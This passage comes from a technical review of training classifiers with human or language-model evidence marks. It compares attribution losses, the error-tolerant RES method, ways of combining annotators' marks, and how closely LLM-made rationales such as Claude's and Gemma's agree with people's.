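The random words did surprisingly well. On HateBRXplain, they gave the same accuracy as the majority vote. On HateXplain, accuracy was 3.7 points lower, but SRA trained on random words scored highest on another measure of overlap with human rationales (0.557, versus 0.539 for the majority vote). A model trained on words from anywhere in a post shouldn't match people this well. Muscato and colleagues say only that they sampled the words randomly. If they sampled from the words annotators had marked, the result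 makes sense, but then this target is another way of combining human marks and not a random-mark control. The main results also include no model trained on labels alone, so we can't tell from them whether any of the rationales improved accuracy.

### Unmarked does not always mean irrelevant

Trusting a mark means accepting that the marked part matters, but treating everything unmarked as irrelevant assumes that the annotator found everything that matters. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *RES*, argue that people usually mark only enough of a picture to convince someone else.

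Losses differ in which of these assumptions they make. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four. Below, M is 1 for a marked region and 0 for an unmarked one, and A is the model's attribution, scaled so that the largest value is 1:

- L1 loss = average over all regions of |M − A|
- Cross-entropy loss = average over marked regions of −log A
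- Outside penalty = sum over unmarked regions of A²
- Energy loss = −(attribution in marked regions / total attribution)

The outside penalty is a version of the loss that Ross and colleagues introduced, in which people could directly specify which features were irrelevant. Researchers make a stronger assumption when they instead treat everything an annotator left unmarked as irrelevant.

Suppose a model recognises a bicycle from its two wheels, which each have an attribution of 1, and ignores the road and the sky, which have 0. The table shows each loss when the annotator marks both wheels, forgets the back wheel, or marks both wheels and the road.

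| Loss | Both wheels | Back wheel missing | Road added |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Outside penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Energy (best value −1) | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

If the annotator forgets the back wheel, every loss except cross-entropy discourages the model from using it. Cross-entropy ignores unmarked regions, so it avoids this problem but also can't discourage shortcuts in those regions. If the annotator includes the road, L1 and cross-entropy push the model to use it, while the other two losses do not.

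Rao and colleagues tested the effect of marks that cover too much by enlarging the training boxes by up to 50%. The Energy loss still concentrated the attributions on the objects almost as well as before, while the results for the L1 loss became markedly worse. The test covered only boxes that are too large, so it doesn't fully support their description of the Energy loss as highly robust to annotation errors. If a box cut off part of an object, the loss would still penalise the model for using that part.

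Treating unmarked areas as irrelevant can help when the shortcut lies in those areas. Rao and colleagues trained models on pictures in which land birds always appeared on land and waterbirds always on water. Using boxes on 1% of the training pictures raised accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss.

They then reversed the marks, treating everything outside the box as evidence, and tested whether the model could name the background. With the Energy loss, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. Bird and background always matched in training, so the labels were effectively the same in both experiments and only the marks differed. This is good evidence that the location of the marks affected what the model learned. In the experiments with HINT, by contrast, inverted maps worked as well as human ones.

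Mark-based augmentation makes similar assumptions. The uncertainty objective in VisFIS hides the marked evidence and trains the model to be unsure. If a comment contains two insults and the annotator marked only one, the model learns to be unsure about a comment that is still insulting. This omission is less of a problem for the sufficiency objective, because the marked insult is enough to justify the label. That objective fails when the annotator leaves out context needed to interpret the marked words, because the model must then predict the label from too little evidence.

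Hong and colleagues prove that, for ideal models, leaving out a relevant feature never lowers the smallest achievable error on familiar data, and raises it if the feature adds information that the others lack. Omitting redundant evidence should therefore be harmless in theory, but an insult that is redundant in one comment may be the only evidence in another, and a model that has learned to ignore it will make a mistake there.

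### Losses that tolerate faulty marks

Gao and colleagues designed RES to allow for incomplete regions and inaccurate borders. Annotators can mark areas that matter and areas that don't, and everything else counts as unknown. In simplified form, the loss is:

loss = max(0, mismatch with the marks − α) + distance from the softened marks

The loss tolerates errors in three ways:

- Both terms cover only pixels that somebody explicitly marked as relevant or irrelevant, so a flower the annotator forgot costs the model nothing.
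- The slack α makes small mismatches free. For this term, the method first turns the model's attributions into yes-or-no values, using a threshold that it adjusts during training.
- A blur softens the marks near their borders. One version, RES-G, uses a fixed blur, and another, RES-L, learns the blur during training.

The blur mainly makes the target less strict just inside the line. It can't extend the evidence into unmarked pixels, because the loss excludes them.

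Gao and colleagues tested RES on photographs of men and women and on scenes from nature and cities. They trained on 100 images per task and tested on 750. Two earlier methods, GRADIA and HAICS, treat the marks as accurate.

| Average of five runs | Accuracy, men/women | Accuracy, scenes | Overlap with marks, men/women | Overlap with marks, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 68.4% | 93.4% | 13.7% | 38.6% |
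| GRADIA | 70.0% | 95.0% | 16.7% | 39.6% |
| HAICS | 69.3% | 94.9% | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| RES-G (fixed blur) | 71.3% | 95.9% | 23.0% | 46.0% |
| RES-L (learned blur) | 70.4% | 95.5% | 23.6% | 44.6% |

RES-G beat training on labels alone by 3.0 and 2.5 points on the two tasks. GRADIA achieved more than half of each gain without tolerating errors in the marks, so tolerating them added about a point, or seven to ten test images. The learned blur was less accurate than the fixed one on both tasks, perhaps because 100 images are too few to learn it well.

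The strongest evidence for tolerating errors in the marks comes from even smaller training sets. With 10 or 20 images of men and women, GRADIA and HAICS did worse than training on labels alone, while RES did better. A few bad marks can hurt performance a lot when there are so few examples to offset them.

It is less clear which part of RES helps. On the men/women task, RES-L beat labels alone at every value of α that Gao and colleagues tried, including 0, so the slack was not essential. They did not compare RES with training on random marks, so some of the gain could come from the extra loss itself. They also drew training and test images from the same collections, so the results are little evidence of how RES would perform on new kinds of image.

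### Collecting better marks

More annotators can make marks more complete, but how much they help depends on how researchers combine the marks. Suppose a 100-word text has 10 relevant words. Each annotator finds any given relevant word with a probability of 60% and wrongly marks any given irrelevant word with a probability of 5%. If they work independently, the expected results are:

| Marks | Relevant words kept, of 10 | Irrelevant words kept, of 90 |
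|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Majority of three | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Union of three | 9.4 | 12.8 |

A majority vote removes most of the mistaken marks but hardly improves coverage. The union of all the annotators' marks contains nearly all the evidence, but more than half of its words are irrelevant. The union is therefore safer when the loss penalises reliance on unmarked words, and a majority vote is safer when the loss requires every marked word to count. In practice, annotators often miss the same subtle evidence, so a real union would be less complete than this one.

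Asking annotators to mark all the evidence helps either way. If clearer instructions raised each annotator's chance of finding a relevant word from 60% to 80%, the majority vote would keep 9.0 relevant words with no more false marks than before. Annotators could also mark areas they are sure are irrelevant, as in RES, so that researchers don't have to guess what an unmarked area means.

Breaking an answer into steps may make people's marks more consistent. For *RADAR* (2025), annotators drew boxes around the parts of a chart that supported an answer, and agreement between them, measured by intersection over union, was about 0.5. Agreement rose to between 0.56 and 0.64 when they marked the evidence for separate reasoning steps, such as identifying the line that represents unfavourable opinions. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had drafted annotations for people to correct, so some of the agreement may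 come from sharing the same drafts.

A second group of people can test whether the marks are sufficient and whether they are complete. Das and colleagues tested sufficiency by showing such a group the sharpened parts of each picture. To test completeness, researchers could hide the marked parts instead. If people can still answer correctly more often than they could from the question alone, the annotators missed some evidence, and researchers could ask them to mark what is left.

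Hiding the marked regions can't be the only test of the marks, because it rewards marking too much. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) reports that deleting the regions people had marked affected a model much more than deleting random regions of the same size. But masks that covered too much, even the whole picture, could have a larger effect still. Researchers should therefore compare masks of equal size, or add a check that people can't answer just as well from a smaller part of the marked area.

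### Marks made by language models

Marks can be useful even if they contain errors. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) took its explanations from simple rules written by experts, such as checking whether a restaurant review contains "delicious". These noisy explanations improved classification in most of the settings tested. A language model can improve on a word list because it can consider the context of each sentence.

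How well a model's marks match people's depends heavily on the task. The four open models that Brandl and Eberle tested agreed moderately well with people on film reviews, where kappa was mostly 0.4 to 0.6. For news articles about forced labour, kappa was 0.21 to 0.48 when the evidence concerned excessive overtime, which has clear cues such as "hours", but only 0.12 to 0.17 when it concerned abuse of vulnerability. Human disagreement probably doesn't explain figures that low, because the marks of the two people who annotated these articles overlapped well (0.73).

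On Climate-Fever, the best model, Gemma 3, scored 0.24 and the others scored 0.12 to 0.18, while pairs of human annotators scored 0.36. A model that marks evidence as well as a typical person should score at least about 0.36, because combining people's marks removes some of their individual quirks.

People and models also chose different kinds of evidence in the articles on forced labour. People tended to mark accounts of what victims had experienced, while the models marked more facts and figures, such as places, organisations and numbers of workers. A classifier trained on the models' marks might therefore learn to select somewhat different evidence from one trained on people's marks.

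Mihaila used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark about 6,000 training sentences from film reviews. On 30 sentences that people had also marked, Claude marked 77% of the words people had chosen, but also many they had not. Some of those extra words may be errors and others may be evidence that people missed, and comparing them with the human marks can't show which are which.

Claude's marks contain information about what people highlight. Mihaila used them to train ExpNet, a small network that converts BERT's attention weights into a score for each word. After training only on Claude's marks for film reviews and grammar, ExpNet matched the human rationales in HateXplain with an F1 of 0.473. The best of 13 existing explanation methods scored 0.396, and random marks scored 0.293. ExpNet had an advantage because it learned from marks and the other methods did not. Its training also left BERT unchanged,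 so the experiment shows that the marks can make explanations more plausible but does not show whether they make a classifier more accurate.

A language model doesn't get tired, so it should avoid some careless omissions. But it can copy other human errors, especially when researchers choose it because its marks resemble people's. Mihaila compared several models and seven prompts and kept the combination that best matched human marks, which favours a model that leaves out what people leave out. Mihaila acknowledges that ExpNet's explanations reflect any biases in the annotations it learned from.

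Errors in model-made marks are harder to average out than errors in human marks, because several runs of the same model are likely to repeat the same mistake, while several people may each overlook different evidence. Using different models would help only if their mistakes differ.

Newer models may mark evidence better than the ones in these comparisons, but closer agreement with people would not by itself make their marks better training targets. Neither Brandl and Eberle nor Mihaila trained the same classifier on human and model marks to see which improved its accuracy. Such a test should use new kinds of text and include random marks. Readers who don't know who made each mark could also judge the words that only the model or only people marked, which would help separate the model's errors from words that people missed.
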